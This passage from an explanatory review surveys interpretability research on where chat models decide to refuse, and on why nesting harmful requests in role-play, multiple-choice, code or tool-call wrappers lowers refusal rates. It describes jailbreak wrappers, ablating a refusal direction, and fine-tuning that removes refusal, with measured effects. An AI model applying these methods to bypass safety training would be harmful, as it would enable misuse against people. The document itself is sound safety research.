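# Where language models decide to refuse when harmful requests are nested

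## How a chat model processes a request, and what nesting changes

Chat models are language models trained to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. Most decline a plain request for help with a crime, but many answer the same request when it is placed inside a longer text, such as a role-play scene, a quiz, a piece of code or an instruction to operate software. A request placed this way is a nested request, and the text around it is the wrapper.

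Wrappers often leave the harmful request in plain view, yet refusal rates can still fall sharply. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) inserted harmful requests from two public test sets into four role-play wrappers without disguising them. Without a wrapper, the four models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the model and the test set. With the wrappers, average refusal rates ranged from 0 to 10.4%. Most of these comparisons also dropped a one-line system message from the wrapped prompts, so the wrapper may not account for the whole drop. Gemma-2-9B provides a cleaner comparison because it had no system message in either condition, and its refusal rate also fell sharply.

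Two different faults could produce that result. In a recognition failure, the wrapper changes what the model computes about the request, so that nothing inside the model marks it as harmful. In a conversion failure, the model represents the harm much as before, but the representation no longer produces a refusal. Both end in the same harmful answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one occurred. A defence that reads harm from the model's internals could catch a conversion failure but not a recognition failure.

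### From tokens to a reply

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 to 42 of them in the models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested). Each layer adds something to each vector, so at any depth the result is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and information that one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

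A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which work in parallel, move information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. Its feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, the vector xᵢ of the token at position i changes within one layer like this:

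x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ(next) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the range x₁ to xᵢ. Wrapper text before a request can therefore change the vectors the model computes over the request's words, while wrapper text after the request can change only what later tokens take from those vectors. The reply starts from the last token of the prompt, so attention heads must carry forward whatever the model has computed about harm over the request's words before it can affect the answer.

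### Three places where a decision could form

Before a chat model receives the user's message, software puts it into a chat template, a fixed arrangement of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Researchers can use these tokens as fixed points for measurement.

The earliest place a model might decide to refuse is the request span, the tokens of the harmful request itself. In a plain prompt, these tokens fill the user's message, so measuring at the message's last token works well. When the request is nested, it may sit in the middle of the message, and the last token can then belong to the wrapper.

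The assistant-start tokens come next. These are the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues count four for Llama-3.1-8B, three for Gemma-2-9B and seven for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, where the template inserts an empty reasoning block. Some measurements also include the marker that closes the user's turn. The assistant-start tokens are the same for every request, but they follow the prompt, so the model can use all of it when processing them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that deleting the template tokens after the instruction sharply reduced refusal of harmful instructions, which led them to read harm and refusal at different positions.

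The last place the decision could happen is the reply, because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. Refusals tend to be visible from the start. In an experiment in *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, the model gave the word "I" an average probability of 0.95 as its first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first token, "Here", averaged 0.26. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct opened with the same few words. Many experiments therefore use the first token as a proxy for refusal, but it gives little evidence of where the decision happened. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* notes that finding the layer at which refusal words rank highest among the predictions does not identify a causal decision point. The decision also need not be final at the first word. In *HARC* (2026),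 Chua, Wu and colleagues average the activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because harm that was hard to detect in the prompt can become detectable as the model writes it out.

### Reading a property and changing it

Suppose a residual stream had two numbers per token instead of thousands. The average vector is (3, 1) over a set of harmful requests and (1, 1) over a set of harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference in means, (2, 0). Taking this difference is the usual way to find a direction, meaning a vector along which some property varies. Dividing (2, 0) by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0).

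Suppose a new prompt produces the state (2.5, 4). Its projection onto the direction is 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. The second coordinate, which might encode the prompt's language or topic, does not affect the projection.

Difference in means picks up anything that separates the two sets, wanted or not. If the harmful requests were all short commands and the harmless ones all long questions, part of the direction would encode length. *Refusal mechanisms*, a post on some early experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat, deals with this by keeping one sentence frame and changing only the object that the user wants to make. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a benign counterpart for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. The meaning of the direction also depends on which sets are compared. *Tool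 Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts benign requests from harmful ones to get a harm direction. For a refusal direction, it uses only harmful requests and subtracts those the model complied with from those it refused.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. In the example, it could be a rule that labels an activation harmful if its first coordinate is above 2. Probes share the weakness just described, and wrappers make it worse because they change a prompt's format along with everything else. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Devbunova (2026) that classifiers trained to tell benchmark prompts from chat prompts mostly tracked the standard benchmark format, not whether the model was actually being evaluated.

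Difference in means and probes give only correlational evidence. They can show that information about harm is present at some token and layer, but not that later parts of the model use it. Researchers have to change the activations and observe the output to test that.

Steering adds a direction to the model's state while it runs. Adding (2, 0) to (2.5, 4) gives (4.5, 4). Ablation removes the state's component along a direction: (2.5, 4) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The first coordinate is now 0, but the harmless average is 1, so an ablated state differs from a typical harmless one. Arditi and colleagues used both operations to identify what they call the refusal direction. Removing it weakens refusal, and adding it induces refusal. Researchers can also ablate part of the model, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero.

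Patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. If the plain version of the same request had produced (3.2, 1.5), a full patch would replace (2.5, 4) with that vector. A narrower patch would replace only the projection, giving (3.2, 4). *Refusal mechanisms* describes an experiment in which the model was given a request for help making a pie, with activations at one token and one layer patched in from a request about a dangerous object. The model responded with a refusal about pies.

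These three methods give causal evidence, but each result supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. In the same experiments, patching six attention heads and doubling their contribution made the model refuse harmless requests. Yet ablating those heads did not stop it from refusing harmful ones. The heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so other routes to refusal must exist.

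An activation can also predict a model's behavior well but have only a weak effect on it. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that low activation along a refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls in all five of their models, with AUC scores of 0.76 to 0.86 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Patching the activation back to its level in plain chat eliminated between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and fewer than half in most models. Where the patch worked, it mostly stopped the model from calling a tool at all. Interventions also need a control, because any damage to a model can change its output. Epifantsev and colleagues ablated the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that promote an answer letter and, as a control, ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers. Only ablating the chosen heads raised the probability of a refusal word, and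 only from under 1% to about 5%.

### Kinds of nested request

Role-play keeps the wording of the request but changes who is supposedly speaking and why. Chowdhury and colleagues divide their wrappers into a persona, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task and the answer's format, so that they can add or remove each part separately.

Code and encoding change the form of the request. It may appear as data in a program, or in a form that the model has to decode first, so it is easier to imagine the model failing to recognize the request than in role-play. Chua and colleagues distinguish code obfuscation, persona framing and rewriting, where an attacker rephrases the request itself. Rewriting is only partly nesting, since the original words are gone.

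A harmful request can also be nested in a list or an answer format, without a story. Epifantsev and colleagues gave two models questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in most of ten open-ended runs. That model answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused. A single letter reveals less than a written explanation, so the multiple-choice answer is less harmful, but the drop in refusals is still very large for such a small change in format.

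Some nested material is harmful but contains no harmful request. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) define a harmful task as one whose intent violates usage policy regardless of the text supplied with it. A harmless task, such as translating or summarising a document, is acceptable in itself, even if the document is harmful. They tested nine models on nine harmless tasks using 1,357 harmful passages, and translation produced harmful output about 51% of the time on average. Whether a model should refuse is less clear here than in the other cases. Chu and colleagues cite a professional code that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public, but a content moderator might need a translation to understand an extremist pamphlet.

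With tool calls, a model can act by sending a structured command to outside software instead of answering in words. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the wording of each harmful request fixed and varied the instructions and tools around it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in ordinary conversation. When the tools were visible, it refused 39.5% if instructed to answer in words and 9.6% if instructed to make the call. This was the largest drop among eight models; the smallest was 15.5 percentage points, in Gemma-4-12B. The requests' harmfulness remained easy to decode from the activations in both settings.

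### Test sets and measures

A handful of public datasets supply most of the requests:

- **AdvBench** is a collection of harmful instructions, of which Chowdhury and colleagues used 520.
- **HarmBench** pairs harmful requests with a standard procedure for scoring attacks.
- **JailbreakBench** contributes a set of 100 harmful instructions.
- **XSTest** tests for exaggerated safety behaviour, or over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request.
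- **AgentHarm** contains harmful tasks for models with tools, each with the software functions that would carry it out.

The refusal rate is the share of responses that decline the request. A high rate is the goal on harmful prompts, while on harmless prompts the rate measures over-refusal. Arditi and colleagues detect refusals by searching for stock apology phrases. This method cannot tell whether the rest of the response is harmful or coherent, so they add a second model that judges harmfulness. Gupta and colleagues instead have a language model classify the text, and they do not count an empty reply or a bare tool call as a refusal.

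The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a judge decides that the model gave the harmful help. Some answers are garbled or evasive and count as neither refusals nor harmful help, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100%. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use separate labels for refusal, harmful compliance and everything else. Over-refusal also needs its own measurement. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), it was almost uncorrelated with harmful compliance (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, had an over-refusal rate of 40.70% and still complied with 11.70% of harmful prompts.

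## The refusal direction

Most research on refusal inside chat models builds on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and could turn refusal off by removing it or on by adding it. Others have since reproduced the effect, but many different directions can control refusal, and a direction that does so need not represent the model's judgement of harm.

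### How the direction was found and tested

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at every layer l and at every template token i after the instruction, and took the difference in means for each combination:

r(i, l) = μ(i, l) − ν(i, l)

Here μ and ν are the averages over the harmful and harmless instructions, respectively. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors.

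To pick one, they tested every candidate on 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless instructions. They measured the log-odds that the reply would open with a typical refusal token, so a score of zero means even odds. Among the candidates that met three conditions, they chose the one whose ablation gave the lowest score on harmful instructions. Adding the direction had to raise the score above zero on harmless instructions, and ablating it could change the model's predictions on harmless instructions only slightly. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because one near the output could stop refusals merely by blocking a word such as "I".

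The best refusal direction came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2-70B, and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen-72B. In nine of the 13 models, the best token was the last one before the reply. In both Llama-3 models, it was the marker that closes the user's turn.

Ablating the direction at every layer and token tested whether it was necessary for refusal. On 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, the models then refused less often and gave more unsafe answers. On the smaller set used for selection, the average refusal score after ablation ranged from −4.2 to −14.4, and even −4.2 means odds of about 70 to 1 against a refusal opening. Adding the vector at its source layer tested whether it was sufficient to cause refusal. On 100 harmless instructions, this led Gemma-7B to refuse a request to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The effect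 was less consistent across models than that of ablation. The average score on harmless instructions reached 7.7 in Llama-3-8B but only 0.1 in Llama-3-70B, which means barely better than even odds of a refusal opening.

Removing the direction did little other damage. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped in all 13 models.

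The direction is not strictly necessary for refusal, however, because in some models surrounding text can prevent harmful answers even after the direction is erased. With the direction erased, Llama-2-7B gave harmful help on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but on only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which includes instructions to answer safely. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen-7B's results barely changed with either its own system prompt or Llama-2's. Some refusals also remained in a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a paper mainly about how over-refusal depends on the task, where ablation lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

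### More than one direction

Difference in means produces one vector per layer and token, so it cannot show how many other vectors would also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to search for vectors that induce refusal when added, remove it when ablated, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

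They found whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the basis vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative (at least one must be positive). They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The quality was uneven. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and the decline was faster in smaller models. For Gemma-2-2B the benefit levelled off at four dimensions.

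Perpendicular refusal directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the difference-in-means direction also became weaker in later layers, and the reverse held too. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) They found several refusal directions that met this criterion, though each new one was generally weaker than the last. Ablating these directions together in Gemma-2-2B worked better with each one added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

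This is good evidence that there is more than one mechanism, but it doesn't show how many there are. All the searches used the same target replies, which the researchers had generated with the help of the original difference-in-means direction, so the searches could easily have missed a mechanism that produces some other kind of refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals made for different reasons. They built 11 sets of prompts that models decline or should decline. These included requests that were harmful, were too incomplete to answer, asked for abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. One set held harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each set. In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosine similarities between these directions were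 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals clustered together, apart from refusals about missing information or abilities.

Yet steering with these directions had much the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, chosen so that unsteered Gemma refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Gemma refused at least 92% of each when any of the 11 directions was added. The refusals differed mainly in style. The direction from prompts that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, the one from incomplete prompts produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral objections or warnings about the law.

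The similarity is less striking than it looks, because the directions' effects can hardly differ once the model refuses nearly everything. The direction from incomplete prompts was an exception. It raised Llama-3-8B's refusals to only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones, and left Qwen-7B's at about 50%.

Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. Joad and colleagues measured how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing after they removed each direction, and compared this with a twelfth direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets:

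| Model | General safety direction | Best single direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The low figures for the safety direction do not fit well with another result in the paper, where ablating a safety direction removed most safety-style refusals and left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on other kinds of prompt. However, the mixed direction has an advantage in all three models, which suggests that the different refusals share a component that no single set isolates well.

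Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for such components in Gemma-2-9B. They fitted one direction that separates harmful requests from neutral questions and another that separates questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, from the same neutral questions. The two directions were about 75° apart. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a difference-in-means refusal direction, and the second had a similarity of 0.24.

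To test whether the two directions have different functions, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating the 250 features most closely tied to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-reference questions at 100%. Ablating the 250 features most closely tied to self-reference cut refusals of self-reference questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. However, the replies to self-reference questions mostly became evasive and seldom gave the requested information.

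They also added the harmful-content vector while the model was answering self-reference questions. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. So adding a direction can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse.

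These experiments used only 10 prompts per category to fit the directions and 10 to 20 to evaluate most effects. The 0.68 figure also warrants caution because the two vectors compared came from the same harmful and neutral prompts and differed only in the fitting method. The results are better evidence for partly separate routes to refusal than for a clean division of the original direction into parts.

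### Redundancy across layers

Arditi's direction comes from one layer, but the ablation test removes it at every layer, so the test cannot show that refusal happens at that one layer. Tests on individual components suggest redundancy instead. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), zeroing any single attention head left the refusal rate unchanged. Zeroing a whole layer's attention output lowered refusal substantially only at the first layer, from 100% to 69%, and also made the text less coherent there. That check used 16 prompts, and the experiments did not cover the MLPs.

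One explanation is that later parts of the network take over when earlier ones fail. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to search for small sets of features whose ablation turns a refusal into compliance. Most of the features they found (77 of 110 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B) were inactive on the prompts in question. Yet when they left these features out of the ablation, the number of prompts that Llama answered harmfully fell from about 600 of 861 to 372, and Gemma's fell from about 280 to 103.

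The likely reason is that the silent features switch on once earlier ones are removed, and restore the refusal. Prakash and colleagues call these hydra features, after the monster that grows new heads. They may not be a dedicated backup system, since most of the features had labels related to punctuation or programming, and only some had labels related to harm or violence. Either the labels are poor or much of what supports refusal has no obvious connection to harm.

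A component may contribute to refusal in the unmodified model even if removing it leaves refusal intact, because redundant components can compensate for its loss. Removing a direction everywhere avoids this problem, but no longer shows which layer produced the refusal.

### One knob, many directions

Directions that point different ways can control refusal in the same way. Suppose, for example, that an activation has three coordinates. Later layers start a refusal when the first is high, and use the second and third to choose the wording. The refusal directions a = (1, 1, 0) and b = (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, within the range that Joad and colleagues found typical. Adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1, so both push equally hard toward refusal, but they lead to different wording.

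Ablation works differently. Suppose a refused request has the state (2, 0, 2). Ablating a gives (1, −1, 2), which leaves half of the refusal signal. Ablating the average of a and b gives (0, −1, 1), which removes the signal entirely. Averaging makes the component that the two directions share larger relative to the components specific to each. The results in the ablation table match this pattern, with the mixed direction far more effective than most single ones.

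Two perpendicular directions can still have an effect in common. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are perpendicular, but adding either one to a vector raises its first coordinate by 1.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how steering vectors take effect in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers obtained refusal vectors in three ways, one by difference in means and two by training, and added them at the same layer. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers identified a circuit, the set of connections between model components that carries its effect. About a tenth of the connections was enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found for one vector also carried the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered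 less than 10%.

So different vectors can act through the same mechanism. The signal within each vector is also redundant, since setting a random selection of about 40% of a vector's coordinates to zero preserved most of its effect.

It is less certain whether ordinary refusals use this machinery, because Cheng and colleagues mapped the effects of artificial steering. They found that steering mostly changes what information attention heads carry and has little to do with where the heads attend. Freezing the heads' attention patterns reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average. This is partly because steering adds the vector to every token, so a head picks it up wherever it attends. In a nested request, only some of the tokens contain the harmful words, and a head that attends to other tokens could miss them.

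There is also evidence that many inputs converge on one direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traced the refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B back to features at layer 5, using three harmless requests on the borderline of refusal. For a request about hugging, one of the strongest influences was a feature for sexual content; for a question about testing bacteria in a laboratory, it was one for infectious disease. Strengthening such a feature made the model refuse, and the reply usually mentioned the same concern. Three hand-written prompts are limited evidence, but the result is consistent with early layers assessing specific topics, middle layers combining those assessments into a general refusal signal, and later layers turning the signal into words.

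### Controlling refusal is not the same as judging harm

Ablation and addition cannot establish that the refusal direction represents whether a request is harmful, so measuring it under a wrapper may not show whether the model still represents the harm. A model might first represent harm, then decide to decline, and then prepare to write "I cannot". Removing any one of these steps could stop the refusal, and adding any one could cause it, so a direction for any of them could pass both tests. Arditi and colleagues therefore had to exclude the last fifth of the layers by rule, because they might otherwise have selected a direction that only promoted the word "I".

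The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, and Arditi and colleagues filtered exceptions out of their validation and test sets. The difference in means therefore mixes the harmfulness of an instruction with the model's refusal of it. The researchers acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear. They call it the "refusal direction" because of its function, and note that it might represent harm, danger or something harder to name.

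Refusals unrelated to harm show this gap clearly. Joad and colleagues derived directions from requests for abilities the models lacked, and these made models refuse as reliably as most of the safety directions did. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied models that either decline a factual question they cannot answer or confidently make up an answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, three methods produced refusal directions 50° to 81° apart. Steering the model along any of them turned most of the invented answers into replies that began like refusals.

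Only about a third of those replies became real refusals, and forcing the opening words without changing the activations produced the same proportion. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers correct. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it. The models were small, and the experiment did not test whether the same directions govern refusals of harmful requests. It does show that a direction can appear to control refusal without representing any judgement of harm.

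The yoga refusal doesn't settle whether the direction represents harm, even though the model gave danger as its reason. The added vector may have made yoga register as dangerous, but it could equally have made the model start refusing, after which danger was the most familiar reason to give. The experiments by Khindkar and Povarova offer better evidence that a direction taken from harmful requests carries some information about harm, because it brought harm-related words into refusals that were already happening for another reason. But the direction can carry some of that information without being the model's assessment of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the refusal direction and a separately measured harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

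When a wrapper around a harmful request lowers the activation along the refusal direction, the model may have failed to recognize the harm (a recognition failure), or it may have recognized the harm but not converted that into a refusal (a conversion failure). Telling these apart requires measuring recognition of harm independently of refusal.

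## Harmfulness as a separate internal signal

To distinguish a signal for harm from a signal for refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues used both kinds and found a signal at the end of the request that tracks whether the request is harmful, and another at the end of the prompt that tracks whether the model refuses. Later experiments on features and on weights support the separation. It is less certain that a given measurement of the harm signal measures harm, because wording and even punctuation can produce the same scores.

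### Four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests, without any wrapper, into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmful ones it accepted, harmless ones it refused, and harmless ones it accepted. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. The refused harmful and accepted harmless requests, where the model behaved as intended, formed two reference clusters. For every other request, the researchers asked which cluster its activation h was closer to:

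score = similarity(h, refused harmful) − similarity(h, accepted harmless)

They did this at the last token of the request and again at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. Both tokens come after the full request, so either could in principle carry the same information. The results were opposite:

| Group | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
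|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations at the end of the request group by harm, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. In a fuller account of the work, Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. Both exceptional groups clustered by harm in every model only at the last token of the request.

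The clustering could also arise if the last prompt token encodes harm too. An accepted harmful request would then land among the harmless ones because the model had misjudged it as harmless by that token. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection themselves and needed an intervention to answer it.

### A question that reverses the answer

The researchers computed one difference in means at the last token of the request, which gives the harmfulness direction, and another at the last token of the prompt, which gives a refusal direction. The two are close to perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1. Yet adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal alone can't show that they do different things.

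Zhao and colleagues therefore designed what they call a reply inversion task. They put the request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. In an ordinary prompt, harm leads to a refusal. Here it leads to a word of agreement, so a signal for harm and a signal for refusing should push the answer in opposite directions. These were the typical results:

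| Request | Answer without steering | Intervention | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction produces refusals on ordinary prompts and "Certainly" on this one. A vector that only promoted refusal words or only promoted agreement could not do both. A change in the model's internal representation of how harmful the request is would explain both effects.

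The last row is the most informative about the refusal direction. Adding that direction to a harmful request switches the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though "No" here means that the request is safe. If the direction represented harmfulness, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The direction seems to push the model toward words of refusal regardless of what they mean.

This also makes the second row harder to interpret. When a model steered toward refusal keeps answering "No" about a harmless request, its assessment of harm may be intact, or the steering may just be promoting the word. In the online discussion of the work, a reader made the related point that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. They expected that without the forced choice, steering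 would produce a mixture of real refusals and answers that amount to "No". The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries information about harm and that the refusal direction does not, but weaker evidence that a model's assessment of harm survives steering toward refusal.

### What jailbreaks and retraining leave in place

Zhao and colleagues then applied both scores to jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The refusal score was negative overall, meaning the prompts were closer to accepted requests than to refused ones. The harm score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak, which fits a conversion failure.

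The harmfulness signal did not stay high for all of them, and other work also finds that jailbreaks can weaken a model's recognition of harm. Chua and colleagues also find separate directions for harm and refusal, but they report that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to reply. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a research update, cites an earlier study in which successful jailbreaks made requests register as less harmful than they were. The reason a jailbreak works may therefore differ from one wrapper to another.

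Retraining can also break refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of compliance until they accepted harmful instructions, and found that this barely changed the internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Their proposed detector, Latent Guard, relies on the signal surviving fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning doesn't change the words of the prompt, so a signal that only reflected wording would survive just as well.

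If the signal does represent harm, its durability may be related to when it forms. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo* extracted harmfulness directions from successive training checkpoints of the open model OLMo. Directions from late in pretraining, before any training to act as an assistant, steered the finished chat model in the expected way, but only weakly. Directions from later training stages worked much better. So the model seems to learn part of the signal from ordinary text, and later training either strengthens it or connects it more firmly to behaviour.

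Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. They suggest this could help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area sometimes weakens its safety in many others. The fine-tuning may mostly alter a refusal signal that all the areas share.

### From harm features to refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for a causal link between the separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which let researchers change the strength of one feature without changing the others.

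Yeo and colleagues started with the ten features in each layer that pointed most closely along the refusal direction. They ranked these by their estimated effect on the first word of the reply, for each of seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that mattered in every category "refusal features" (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and those that mattered only in some categories "harm features".

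They then multiplied the strengths of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens that end the prompt. As a control, they did the same to random sets of features 100 times larger:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in refusal features after changing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Same, after changing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in probability of "I" after changing harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
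| Same, after changing random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This is causal evidence that the harm features feed the refusal features. The names "harm" and "refusal" are less certain, because Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how many categories shared them rather than by what they represent. Their search also could not find a harm feature that pointed away from the refusal direction. The result resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm varies by category and refusal does not, but here it is partly true by definition because of how the features were sorted.

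The same features give a way to examine jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests that someone had rephrased to look innocent, and had another model rewrite them bluntly. They kept the cases where the blunt version drew a refusal, then measured how much weaker each set of features was in the disguised version:

| | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
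| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

Llama's successful jailbreaks look like failures to convert recognized harm into refusal, because the refusal features weakened four times as much as the harm features. Gemma lost about half of its harm features as well, so part of its failure may lie in recognition. But most of Gemma's loss came at the template tokens rather than over the words of the request, so it could also reflect harm information that never reached the end of the prompt. In either case, jailbreaks from the same dataset seem to have worked differently in the two models.

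In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues left the request unchanged and appended text that framed it as fiction or satire. In an example from Gemma, a single framing word sharply reduced the refusal features, and changing the harm features after that word had much less effect. Because the word came after the request, it probably interfered with how later tokens used the harm information. A simpler explanation is that the word had already removed most of the refusal, so changing the harm features could remove little more.

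### Deleting weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. They asked whether generating harmful content, refusing it, explaining why it is harmful and detecting it depend on the same weights. For each weight W, they estimated its contribution to a behaviour with

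score(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is high when the model gives the target response a low probability. A negative score means that setting W to zero would make the response less likely. The researchers found the weights that most supported harmful responses, spared those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. Researchers call this pruning.

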